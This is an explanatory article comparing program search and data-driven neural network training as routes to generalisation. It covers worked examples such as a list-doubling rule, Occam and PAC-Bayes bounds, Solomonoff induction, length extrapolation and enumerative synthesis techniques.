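# Program search and large training datasets as routes to generalisation

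## What are the two ways to generalise from examples?

Machine learning is the study of computer systems that learn a task from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote for it. An example usually pairs an input with its correct output, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or a French sentence with its English translation. A system that merely stored its examples would reproduce them perfectly but be useless for any other input. The goal is generalisation, which means producing correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples.

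One way to generalise from examples is to search through many possible programs for one that reproduces the examples, then run that program on new inputs. This is called program search, program synthesis or program induction. The other way is data-driven learning, in which a person sets up a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, now nearly always a neural network, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the formula's outputs match a large collection of examples. Data-driven learning produced the image recognisers, translators and chatbots in daily use, but it needed enormous datasets. Program search can sometimes recover a rule from three examples, so researchers keep asking whether it could do some of the same tasks with far less data.

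A system can generalise to new inputs of a familiar kind or to inputs of a new kind. Suppose it has learned from lists of one to nine numbers. A list of seven numbers that was not among its examples is new but of a familiar kind, because the process that made the examples could also have made it. A list of ninety numbers is an input of a new kind. Researchers call success on inputs of a new kind extrapolation, and *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a study of how neural networks combine what they have learned, uses the word for lengths outside the training range. A system can be nearly perfect on familiar kinds of input and fail badly at extrapolation, even when the rule it has to learn is very simple.

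### One rule, learned both ways

*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) tested people and computer models on 100 rules about lists. One of them turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], [6, 9, 2, 8, 0, 5] into [6, 6, 9, 9, 2, 2, 8, 8, 0, 0, 5, 5], and [9, 2] into [9, 9, 2, 2]. The rule is to write every item twice, in order.

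A program searcher begins with a small programming language. The basic operations of that language are its primitives. In the language that Rule and colleagues used, they include a test for whether a list is empty, "head" (the first item of a list), "tail" (everything after the first item), an operation that puts an item on the front of a list, a choice between two results, some arithmetic, and a way for a function to call itself. Computer scientists call a small language made for one kind of task a domain-specific language, or DSL. All the rules that programs in the language can express make up the searcher's hypothesis space, the set of everything it could in principle return. The searcher runs candidate programs on the example inputs and throws out those that give a wrong output. Among the survivors is this one, with the bar meaning "put these items in front of that list":

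```
double(xs) = if xs is empty, then xs
             else [head(xs), head(xs) | double(tail(xs))]
```

On the original example it runs as follows:

```
double([1, 3, 9, 7])
= [1, 1 | double([3, 9, 7])]
= [1, 1, 3, 3 | double([9, 7])]
= [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9 | double([7])]
= [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7 | double([])]
= [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]
```

A list of forty numbers takes forty such steps instead of four, and each step is the same. We can prove that the program works for lists of any length. It is right for the empty list, and if it is right for every list of n items, it is right for every list of n + 1, because it just writes the extra item twice.

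The proof is about this program, though, and doesn't show that it is the one the user wanted. Many other programs fit the examples. One stores the three pairs in a table and returns an empty list for anything else. Another doubles the items of any list with fewer than ten items and returns longer lists unchanged. To choose among them, the searcher needs a prior, which is a preference among rules that it has before it receives the examples. In *Synthesizing Data Structure Transformations from Input-Output Examples* (2015), Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig gave every operation a positive weight and had their searcher, λ², return the program with the lowest total weight that fits the examples. Under that scheme, a table of cases loses to a simpler rule, as does a needless exception for long lists. If the user wanted the exception, λ² would return a program that gave the wrong answer for every long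 list.

λ² took 0.11 seconds and three examples to find this rule. Feser and colleagues chose those three examples; with examples drawn at random, λ² needed five to succeed in nine trials out of ten. Scrybe, a later search tool described in *Program Synthesis Using Example Propagation* (2022), finds the rule in 2.44 milliseconds.

A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and other simple steps, with no built-in operations on lists. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in the chain. It takes the input list as numbers and predicts the output one item at a time. Training starts with random weights. It then compares the network's predictions with the correct outputs for a batch of examples, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats these steps thousands of times. The network's hypothesis space is the set of all functions that some setting of the weights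 computes. This set is vast and includes functions that double short lists and do something else to long ones. The network's prior comes from its design, starting weights and training procedure, and can't be read off as an explicit table.

A network trained on thousands of pairs for the doubling rule would very probably do well on lists of familiar length. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) reports this kind of success on the closely related task of repeating a whole sequence. Its recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state, were trained on a million random sequences of up to nine symbols from a set of thirty. All the variants solved the task on 5,000 sequences that were not in the training set. They could not have done this by memorising, since there are about twenty trillion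 possible sequences of length nine alone.

Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, trained networks to copy strings of 40 digits and then tested them on strings of 400, where most did poorly. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, copied 3% of the strings perfectly, and the LSTM, a standard recurrent network, copied 9%. Both got about half of the individual digits right, so part of the rule had carried over. A modified Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly reached 35%. Only a network called the Neural GPU copied them all, and its designers had trained it with a special curriculum, a planned order of examples.

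Eight years later, the standard designs still have this difficulty, at least at small scale. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500, across fifteen tasks that included writing a whole string twice. Nineteen Transformer runs mastered the training lengths, but none extrapolated to longer strings. Nineteen LSTM runs also mastered the training lengths, and twelve extrapolated, all on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory however long the input is. Duplicating a string takes more memory as the string gets longer, because the network has to hold all of it. One Transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly but had fallen to chance by length 50.

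He and Wu's explanation is that the network's answer comes to depend on a quantity that keeps growing with the input, such as a position or a count. The doubling rule shows how this could happen. Item k of the output equals item k/2 (rounded up) of the input, so a network can get every training list right by using k to decide which input item to fetch, such as input item 4 for output item 7. If no training list had more than 40 numbers, no example constrained what the weights do at k = 81. He and Wu prove that for any learner of this sort, there is another that behaves identically in every situation the training inputs produce but answers differently on some longer input. No amount of data within the training lengths can distinguish the two. The recursive program avoids this problem because each of its steps depends only on whether the list is empty and what its first item is.

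Program search can also find programs that fit the examples but generalise wrongly, such as one that stops doubling at ten items. A penalty on every operation counts against such a program, whereas ordinary network training is not guaranteed to penalise the equivalent solution.

Neural networks can extrapolate beyond the range of their training data, as several experiments below show, but *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that large jumps in length remain hard to achieve reliably. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) goes too far in stating that networks succeed only within that range.

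### Where the two methods come from

Program search is the older way of generating software automatically, and it began with logical specifications rather than examples. In the 1960s and 1970s researchers tried to derive programs from complete specifications by proving that a suitable output always exists and then extracting a program from the proof. The results were provably correct, but writing the specification was often as hard as writing the program. Examples are much easier to supply, and during the 1970s researchers built systems that inferred small programs in the language Lisp from a few inputs and outputs. Inductive logic programming followed around 1990. Its systems learned logical rules from examples together with facts and definitions supplied by people, and they had some early success with recursive programs such as sorting before progress slowed. FlashFill, a feature of Excel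 2013 that infers a table transformation from the user's examples, brought the method to a mass audience. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was by then on the rise. In 2012 a network trained on more than a million labelled photographs won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and larger datasets and networks brought further gains for years afterwards. Researchers have since combined the two approaches. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) follows program synthesis from its logical beginnings to language models trained on huge collections of code, and on to hybrids of the two.

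### What can stand in for data

λ² learned the doubling rule from three examples, but most of what went into the result was not in those examples. A learner can get what it needs from three kinds of input.

Task examples are the input-output pairs for the rule that the system has to learn now. λ² had three.

Background data come from other tasks or from general text, and they influence the learner before it starts the task. λ² had none. Neural networks usually get them through pretraining, in which engineers first train the network on a large, general body of data. A pretrained language model shown the three doubling pairs may give the right answer for a fourth list without further training. It no longer needs the thousands of doubling pairs, but it has already been trained on an immense amount of text, much of it computer code that handles lists.

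Built-in knowledge is what people wrote into the system by hand, and λ² had a good deal of it. Feser and colleagues supplied operations for transforming whole lists, such as "map", which applies one function to every item, and "filter", which drops the items that fail a test. They also wrote rules for eliminating programs early. Map never changes the length of a list and filter never increases it, so a single example in which a list of four numbers becomes a list of eight rules out every program that applies either of them directly to the input. Another rule restricts the search to programs of the right type, so if the examples turn lists into lists, λ² skips programs that return a single number.

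The fourth requirement is computation, and a method needs more of it when it has less of the others. When Feser and colleagues switched off the type rule, the search for the doubling program took 378 seconds instead of 0.11, and on over 60% of their test problems the search did not finish within ten minutes. Choosing good examples also takes knowledge. To learn to check whether a list contains a given item, λ² needed 8 examples from an expert but 88 random ones, mainly because a random item is seldom in a random list, so nearly all the random examples had the answer "no".

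Networks can make the same trades. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used computation to generalise to longer inputs. They trained an ordinary Transformer to copy two million strings of one to ten digits. Then they had it copy 50,000 strings that were one digit longer, added its outputs to the training set as correct answers, trained it further, and repeated the process. After about a hundred rounds, it perfectly copied strings of more than 120 digits, twelve times the length of the longest original example. Beyond ten digits, it trained only on its own outputs, about five million examples in total, following a schedule that people had designed. On multiplication and mazes, errors in the self-generated examples accumulated and the method failed until Lee and colleagues added filters to remove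 suspect answers. Starting from a pretrained model sped up the process on several tasks, so background data reduced the computation needed.

Researchers can also build knowledge into the network itself. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) attached an external memory to a network, which could then copy sequences longer than those it was trained on, while an LSTM failed. It could also repeat a sequence more than ten times, the most it had seen in training, but it lost count of the repeats. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), the source of He and Wu's fifteen tasks, found that networks with a stack or a tape for memory extrapolate on harder tasks than networks without one. He and Wu went further and designed their network's memory by hand, as a set of counters that the network can move but whose values it never receives. They trained only the part that controls this memory. This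 network did learn to duplicate strings of up to 500 symbols after training on strings of up to 40. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with larger counters swapped in, it reversed a string of a million symbols without an error.

The hand-made memory also limited what could be learned. With three counters, no run could fit even the training lengths for multiplication or for sorting five kinds of symbol, much as a program searcher cannot return a rule that its primitives cannot express. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with even more built-in structure. This Transformer evaluates logical expressions, and has only 280 weights and a component made to track how deeply brackets are nested. It trained on expressions one or two levels deep and was then exact on deeper ones. When every expression is fully bracketed,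 as these were, the task mostly requires counting brackets.

Whether search can substitute for data therefore depends on which input it would replace. It can replace task examples, and did so with little computation for the doubling rule. It can also replace background data where people can write down operations that suit the task. That is easy for lists but much harder for photographs, because nobody can say in a few lines what makes a picture a picture of a dog. But search itself relies on built-in knowledge, so removing some of that knowledge either increases the computation needed, as it did for λ² without its type rule, or removes the rule being sought from the hypothesis space.

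## Why can a short program generalise from a handful of examples?

λ² found the doubling rule from three examples, and counting goes a long way towards explaining how so few could be enough. There are not many short programs. If one of them reproduces several varied examples, it is unlikely to have done so by luck. A larger collection of candidates has more chances of a lucky fit, so it takes more examples to weed out the impostors. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth turned this idea into a theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987), named after the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

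### Counting the lucky programs

Let H be the hypothesis space, fixed before the learner receives any examples, and suppose that it contains the right rule. Each example is a random input with its correct output, and new inputs come from the same source. A rule's error is the share of new inputs for which its output is wrong.

If a single rule has an error rate above ε, a random example agrees with it with probability below 1 − ε, so m independent examples all agree with it with probability below (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and m = 50, that bound is about 1 in 200.

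H may contain a great many such bad rules, though certainly no more than |H|, the total number of rules in it. The chance that at least one of them survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is below |H| × (1 − ε)^m. Because 1 − ε is never larger than exp(−ε), we can replace the power with an exponential, demand that the result be no larger than a small number δ, and take logarithms:

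```
|H| × (1 − ε)^m  ≤  |H| × exp(−εm)  ≤  δ

m  ≥  (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε
```

With that many examples, we can be confident at level 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits them all has an error of at most ε, however the learner found the rule.

Suppose a language has 16 primitives and we allow programs of up to 8 symbols. There are 16 + 16² + … + 16⁸ of these, just under 4.6 billion, so ln|H| is about 22.2. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the bound gives (22.2 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 250 examples. Allowing a ninth symbol multiplies the number of programs by 16 but raises the requirement by only about 28 examples. The number of examples needed grows linearly with program length, even though the number of candidates to search grows exponentially.

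### From 250 examples to three

The bound is 250 examples, still far more than three, because it has to cover the worst case, in which billions of wrong programs are each wrong only slightly more than 10% of the time. Wrong programs that output lists usually fail much more often than that. To match the doubling rule on [1, 3, 9, 7], a program must produce eight particular numbers in the right order. A program that sorts the list, reverses it or adds one to every item fails on nearly every input.

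A program that is wrong on more than 99.9% of inputs matches four random examples with probability below 0.001⁴, or one in a trillion. Multiplying by 4.6 billion programs gives less than a 0.5% chance that any such program matches all four, so four examples are enough to exclude them. At 95% confidence, three examples would exclude only programs that are wrong on more than about 99.98% of inputs.

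The number of examples needed depends heavily on how rich the outputs are. If the answers were "yes" or "no", a program unrelated to the right rule would be right about half the time, and ruling out all such programs would take 37 examples. Unbalanced answers require even more, which is why λ² needed so many random examples to learn list membership.

Programs that are wrong only in rare cases are much harder to exclude. Suppose one list in a thousand has ten or more items. The program that stops doubling at ten items then has a 99.6% chance of fitting four random examples and a 78% chance of fitting 250. It would take about 3,000 random examples to have a 95% chance of excluding it. A teacher who knows about the danger can exclude it with a single list of ten items.

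If the source of examples never produces a list of ten items, a program with a faulty exception for such lists has zero error as the theorem defines it. The learner can then rule it out only by preferring the program without the exception.

### Shortness as a preference

A fixed limit of eight symbols is an awkward way to express that preference. If the limit is too low, the right program is outside the hypothesis space, and if it is too high, we pay for it in examples. A more flexible method gives every program h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than one, and lets each program have its own share of the permitted failure chance, δ × P(h). The same argument then shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, any program that fits all m examples has an error of at most

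```
(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m
```

Equal weights of 1/|H| give the original bound. If short programs get larger weights, they need fewer examples to reach the same confidence. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that needs no limit on length. In the 16-primitive language, it gives about 140 examples for a program of three symbols and 300 for a program of eight. The extra 50 or so, compared with the earlier figure, are needed because no limit was set in advance.

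If no program's code is the beginning of another's, each program of n bits can be given a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and the weights will add up to no more than one, so they can serve as prior probabilities. A program ten bits shorter than another starts out 1,024 times as probable. A Bayesian learner multiplies this prior by the probability of the examples under each program. When there is no noise, that second factor is either one or zero, so the shortest program that fits the examples has the highest posterior probability.

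When the examples contain errors, the same calculation becomes the principle of minimum description length, which is to choose the program that minimises the combined length of the program and the corrections its outputs need. A few mistyped examples then take fewer bits to list as exceptions than to build into the rule. A table that stores the three doubling pairs fits perfectly, but it needs about 80 bits for its 24 output numbers and grows with every new pair, while the recursive program stays the same size.

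Blumer and his co-authors allowed programs longer than the shortest one, which is computationally infeasible to find for some kinds of rule. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that a rule may be much longer than the true one, as long as its length grows more slowly than the number of examples. Li, Tromp and Vitányi summarise the lesson in *Sharpening Occam's Razor* by saying that compression is sufficient for learning.

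### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff extended the preference for short programs to every program that a general-purpose computer can run. In his setup, the computer reads an endless stream of coin tosses as its program and writes out a sequence of bits as it goes. Any particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The universal prior of a sequence is the total probability of all the streams that make the computer write it, so most of the weight goes to sequences that have short programs. To predict the next bit, we compare the prior of the sequence so far followed by a 1 with the prior of that sequence followed by a 0.

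Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the method's predictions converge to the correct ones on every sequence that some program could generate. On any sequence, its accumulated loss exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a constant, which depends on the rival's weight in the prior.

No computer can make these predictions, however. If a program could, we could run it at each step and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence would be computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor would never converge on it. So a predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence cannot be computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in 1963 against an earlier attempt at a universal method. We can approximate Solomonoff's predictions by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but we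 never know how close we are, and any computable rule for when to stop loses the guarantee of success on every computable sequence.

The guarantee also concerns the long run. With a handful of examples, the constant matters, and it depends on the computer or language we choose, because a program that is short in one can be long in another.

### Does simplicity do the work?

The proof of the Occam bound uses only the number of rules in H. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that a set containing only the most complex rules would therefore do just as well, so the theorem does not support preferring simple rules. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there is often no most complex rule, because programs can be arbitrarily long. More importantly, the set has to contain the right rule or something close to it, and a learner who knows nothing about the rule has no way to pick a small set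 that does. Length provides a workable order because it starts at zero and includes every program, so the learner can raise the length limit until a program fits the examples.

They agree with Herrmann, though, that the theorem doesn't make simple rules more likely to be true. Averaged over all possible rules, a learner that prefers short programs does no better than one that guesses. Sterkenburg has a similar doubt about Solomonoff's method. The method succeeds because it gives some positive weight to every computable possibility, and one can define the same family of priors without mentioning short descriptions.

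I take the upshot to be conditional.

A few examples with detailed outputs can be enough to identify the right rule if that rule has a short program in the chosen language. Whether it does depends on the world and the language, and no theorem guarantees it.

### Learning from a single example

In the doubling task, every input has exactly one correct output. Other tasks give only examples of a relation, and a preference for short rules can then go badly wrong. In *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, Muggleton (2023) uses an IQ-style puzzle: "alice" is to "ECILA" as "bert" is to what? Most people infer that the rule is to reverse the word and capitalise it, and answer "TREB". But the rule "any word goes with any other" also fits the example, and it is about as short as a rule can be.

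Muggleton's remedy is to prefer specific rules as well as short ones. He defines the generality of a rule as the probability that a randomly drawn pair satisfies it. If the teacher draws examples from the pairs that satisfy the true rule, a rule with half the generality makes each observed example twice as probable. With m examples the advantage is a factor of 2^m, so specificity matters more as examples accumulate.

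When a program is learned from one example, Muggleton's upper bound on the expected error is 4.66 × g, where g is the generality of the true rule, meaning the fraction of all pairs that satisfy it. If half of all pairs satisfy the rule, the bound is 2.33, which is useless because an error can't exceed 1. If fewer than one pair in a thousand satisfies it, the bound is below half a percent.

Muggleton tested the idea with DeepLog, a system that looks for the logic program with the fewest clauses and tries specific programs before general ones. From the single string "abcdefcdefgh", it inferred the pattern "ab, then any number of repetitions of cdef, then gh" in 0.71 seconds on a laptop. The pattern's generality was about 0.0009, which gives an expected accuracy above 99.57%. From one escape route out of a 16-storey building, DeepLog produced a program that leads to the exit from three different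 starting positions on any floor. It also learned to reverse and capitalise words. DeepLog relied on a good deal of built-in knowledge as well as the single example, since it had a library of 62 primitive relations that Muggleton developed while working through 57 problems.

The bound is weaker than it seems because Muggleton measures error over all pairs, and a specific rule rejects nearly all of them. A rule that accepts only "alice" with "ECILA" therefore also has an error below g, although it gives no answer for "bert". Specificity protects against rules that accept too much, but getting to "TREB" also requires a preference for short rules, in a language where reversing and capitalising take few symbols to express.

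### Why do neural networks generalise?

The counting bound is too loose to explain why large neural networks generalise. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. For an error of 10%, the bound gives about 220 million examples. Yet networks with millions of weights classify new pictures well after training on 50,000 pictures.

Counting the functions more carefully wouldn't help much, because the space of functions is that large. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels perfectly. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that this is why the traditional bounds were vacuous, meaning they guaranteed nothing. Networks must therefore generalise through a preference for some of the functions that fit the data over others.

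Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the weighted bound already covers this case. For a rule that may also make mistakes on its n training examples, it becomes:

```
error on new inputs  ≤  error on training inputs
                        + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )
```

To apply the bound, engineers train a network, compress it, and use the size of the compressed file as its description length. The bound then depends on the file size rather than the number of weights. But the compression has to be drastic. With 50,000 training pictures, the bound's second term stays below ten percentage points only if the file is smaller than about 1,400 bits, or 180 bytes.

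PAC-Bayes bounds, a refinement from the late 1990s, reduce the number of bits needed to describe a network. If a whole region of weight settings works about equally well, one needs only enough bits to specify the region, not the exact value of each weight. Wilson reports that researchers used such methods to prove that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives 40.9% as the best earlier error bound for one network on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories and more than 1.2 million training photographs. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends meaningful bounds to language models with up to 70 billion weights.

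These results show that trained networks can be simple in the sense the theorem requires. However, the bounds usually apply to a compressed version of the network, and earlier bounds for language models covered models altered so heavily that they wrote poor text. The bounds also don't explain why training produces compressible networks.

### Measuring the preference for simple functions

One answer is that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). They repeatedly set the weights of a small network with seven yes/no inputs at random and recorded which function it computed. The most frequent functions all had low complexity, which they estimated by how well a standard compression method shortens a function's list of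 outputs.

To test whether a bias towards simple functions causes generalisation or merely accompanies it, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of the bias. They used functions of seven yes/no inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, giving 2^128 possible functions. They trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of those at random does no better than chance on the rest. In networks of a certain type, starting from more widely spread random weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly.

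The bias towards simple functions must have the right strength, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the networks that generalised well, the probability of each function roughly halved with each extra bit, which cancelled this growth and kept complex functions from together outweighing simple ones. The other networks favoured the simplest functions over the average function by a factor of about 10^25, but this bias was still too weak for them to generalise well.

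Mingard and colleagues also limited the complexity of the functions a learner could choose, then raised the limit. The random learner's error grew in proportion to the limit, as the Occam bound predicts. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, because the network had little tendency to choose more complex functions.

The training procedure seems to matter less than one might expect. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they fitted the data, and these networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

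### Where the two kinds of simplicity part ways

Networks do not always easily learn functions that a short program can express. Singhal and colleagues trained a network with 75 million weights on 100,000 strings of 100 bits, each labelled by whether the number of ones in ten hidden positions was odd or even. The network fitted every training example but got only 50.7% of new strings right, about the same as guessing. A few lines of Python express the rule, and their bound guarantees 99.5% accuracy for a program of that length that fits 100,000 examples.

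In principle, the task needs very little data. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and any two choices give different answers on exactly half of all strings. By the counting argument, 49 random examples are enough to identify the right choice with 95% confidence. But knowing nine of the ten positions doesn't help predict the label, so a procedure that improves its guess gradually gets no signal that it is getting closer. Singhal and colleagues prove that, for a simplified form of network training with limited numerical precision, the number of examples must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible choices.

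Simplicity can also mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a problem has resisted solution for decades, a simple solution that fits the data probably relies on a superficial feature of that data and will fail when conditions change. The Occam bound does not rule this out, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the examples. A short program that fits the examples by using such a feature has the same weakness.

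### Is deep learning a kind of program search?

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman suggests that program search and deep learning may have more in common than they appear to. He hypothesises that deep learning works because training finds compact procedures made of reusable parts, which makes it a feasible approximation of Solomonoff's ideal.

Furman's clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Researchers train such a network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorises them but remains at chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly 100%, which is called grokking. Researchers found that the network had learned to place each number at an angle on a circle. It combines the angles of the two inputs using trigonometric identities, then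 selects the answer whose angle matches the sum. This algorithm took shape at about the time the network began to generalise. His other main case is a network that classifies photographs. Its detector for dog heads draws on simpler detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and its edge detectors serve many categories.

Furman himself says that such cases don't show that networks always work this way, or that training consistently favours simple solutions. These are the cases researchers managed to understand, and networks that are harder to interpret may work quite differently. Nor has anyone explained how small adjustments to continuous weights could search efficiently through programs. Calling this program synthesis also risks stretching the term, which ordinarily means searching in an explicit language for a program that a person can read, run and check. A trained network doesn't provide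 such a program until someone has done the difficult work of taking the network apart.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the network's search uses far more data than program search. The network had about 3,800 examples of addition with remainder. If the 16-primitive language included addition, remainder and the number 113, six random examples would be enough to exclude every program of up to eight symbols that agrees with the rule no more often than chance, or one time in 113. Plain addition is right for about half of all pairs, but one well-chosen example, such as 100 + 50 = 37, excludes it.

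## How is the program found, and how fast does the search grow?

A few examples may be enough to identify a rule, but a search method still has to find a program that expresses it among all the programs in the language. The most direct method is to list programs from the smallest up and run each one on the examples. Bottom-up enumeration does this by combining small programs into larger ones.

Suppose the task examples are 3 → 7 and 5 → 11. The language has three leaves, or smallest programs: the input x and the constants 1 and 2. It also has the operators + and ×, each of which joins two programs. If we measure a program's size by its number of leaves, there are 3 programs of size one. A program of size two has an operator with a leaf on either side, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. For larger sizes, we also have to count the ways of bracketing the leaves:

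```
size   bracketings × leaves × operators   programs
 1          1      ×    3   ×     1              3
 2          1      ×    9   ×     2             18
 3          2      ×   27   ×     4            216
 4          5      ×   81   ×     8          3,240
 5         14      ×  243   ×    16         54,432
```

The growth factor rises from 6 to 12 to 15 to nearly 17, and approaches 24. There are about 147 billion programs of size ten.

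The rule behind the examples is 2x + 1, which this language can write as (x + x) + 1. Ten of the 216 programs of size three compute it, so a search that tries programs in order of size finds one within 237 attempts.

### Merging programs that behave alike

Many of those attempts are wasted. On the inputs 3 and 5, the leaves x, 1 and 2 give the outputs (3, 5), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The 18 programs of size two give these outputs:

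| Outputs on 3 and 5 | Programs |
|---|---|
| (6, 10) | x + x, x × 2, 2 × x |
| (4, 6) | x + 1, 1 + x |
| (5, 7) | x + 2, 2 + x |
| (3, 3) | 1 + 2, 2 + 1 |
| (4, 4) | 2 + 2, 2 × 2 |
| (9, 25) | x × x |
| same as a leaf | x × 1, 1 × x, 1 × 1, 1 + 1, 1 × 2, 2 × 1 |

The 18 programs of size two produce only six new pairs of outputs, so the search keeps one program for each new pair and discards the rest. To build programs of size three, it joins the three leaves to these six programs, in either order and with either operator. That makes 72 candidates instead of 216. One of them adds 1 to x + x and gives (7, 11), which solves the task. If the search had continued, it would have kept 16 new programs of size three and tried 264 candidates of size four instead of 3,240.

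Two programs are observationally equivalent if they give the same outputs on all the example inputs. *EcoSearch* (2024) explains why merging such programs loses no solution. A larger program's output depends only on the outputs of its parts, so replacing a part with an equivalent one of the same or smaller size doesn't change the program's outputs on the examples.

Merging programs that give the same outputs on the examples may greatly change the results on other inputs. With 3 → 7 as the only example, the searcher would treat x + 2 + 2 and 2x + 1 as equivalent and keep whichever it built first. A new example can therefore split a group that the searcher has already merged.

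Barke, Peleg and Polikarpova (2020), in *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis*, show how much merging shrinks the search and where it is no longer enough. Their sample task is to remove angle brackets from text, using an operation that replaces only the first occurrence of a string. There are four leaves, joining takes two strings and replacement takes three, so one round of combination yields 4² + 4³ = 80 programs, which merging reduces to 15. The second round still produces 1,023 programs and the third about 30 million. The solution for two of the examples is in the third round, and the search had not found it after 20 minutes.

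The order of the search made a larger difference. Each round adds one level of nesting, so it includes programs with many parts as well as programs with few. When Barke and colleagues instead ordered programs by size, counting operators as well as leaves, the solution, which has size 10, was among at most 2,048 programs and took one second to find. With the third example, the shortest solution has size 19, and the same method failed to find it in 20 minutes.

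Giving up the preference for small programs can speed up a search, but it weakens generalisation. CVC4, which won the 2019 competition for program-search tools, solved more problems than Barke and colleagues' tool, Probe, but its programs were on average nine times as large. On the few problems with a larger test set, CVC4's programs were right on only 68% of unseen inputs, while Probe's were right on all of them. Probe learns during the search which operations look promising, which let it solve 91 of 140 problems in ten minutes each, while plain bottom-up search solved 44.

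The searcher can merge only programs that it can run. A top-down searcher starts from an outline and fills in the gaps, so most of its programs are incomplete, and *Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search* (2023) notes that it can use only weaker forms of equivalence. *Efficient Bottom-Up Synthesis for Programs with Local Variables* (2023) explains that local variables cause a similar problem. If y stands for each item of a list in turn, the searcher can't run the fragment "y + 1" until it knows which list. In languages whose variables change value as the program runs, a fragment's inputs may differ from those in the examples. *The SemGuS Toolkit* (2024) calls pruning in that case an open research question.

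### Storing many programs at once

Version-space algebra works backwards from the output. For each example, it builds one compact structure representing every program in the language that fits it, then combines the structures for different examples. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) used this approach for the method behind FlashFill.

One of Gulwani's tasks is to rewrite phone numbers in a uniform format, such as "(425)-706-7709" as "425-706-7709". The program must build the output by joining pieces, each of which is either a fixed string or a part of the input. The 12-character output can be cut into pieces in 2,048 ways, but it has only 78 stretches of adjacent characters, and the ways to produce one stretch don't depend on how the program produces the others. Gulwani's algorithm draws a graph with a node for each position in the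 output and an edge for each stretch. It labels each edge with all the ways to produce that stretch, such as "the second number in the input" for "706". Any path from the start of the output to its end, with one way chosen on each edge, is then a program that fits the example.

If each stretch could be produced in ten ways, the graph would hold 780 entries and represent about 2.9 trillion programs.

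To add a second example, the algorithm builds a second graph and keeps only the programs that are in both graphs. "Take the first three characters" works for "323-708-7700" but not for "(425)-706-7709", where it gives "(42". "Take the first number" works for both, so the algorithm keeps it. If no single program fits all the examples, the algorithm divides them into groups and looks for a test on the input that tells the groups apart. Finally, it ranks the remaining programs to choose one, preferring programs with fewer pieces and parts of the input over fixed strings.

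On more than 100 problems from help forums and Microsoft's Excel team, the algorithm took less than 0.1 seconds on average. No problem needed more than four rounds of examples from the user.

The speed depends on a carefully restricted language. Gulwani left out some common ways of describing text patterns because including them would have stopped the algorithm from listing the matching patterns efficiently. The language also could not express several tasks, such as turning a date into a day of the week. More generally, working backwards is practical only when an output could have been produced in only a few ways. A short string has few pieces, but infinitely many pairs of numbers add up to 7 if fractions are allowed.

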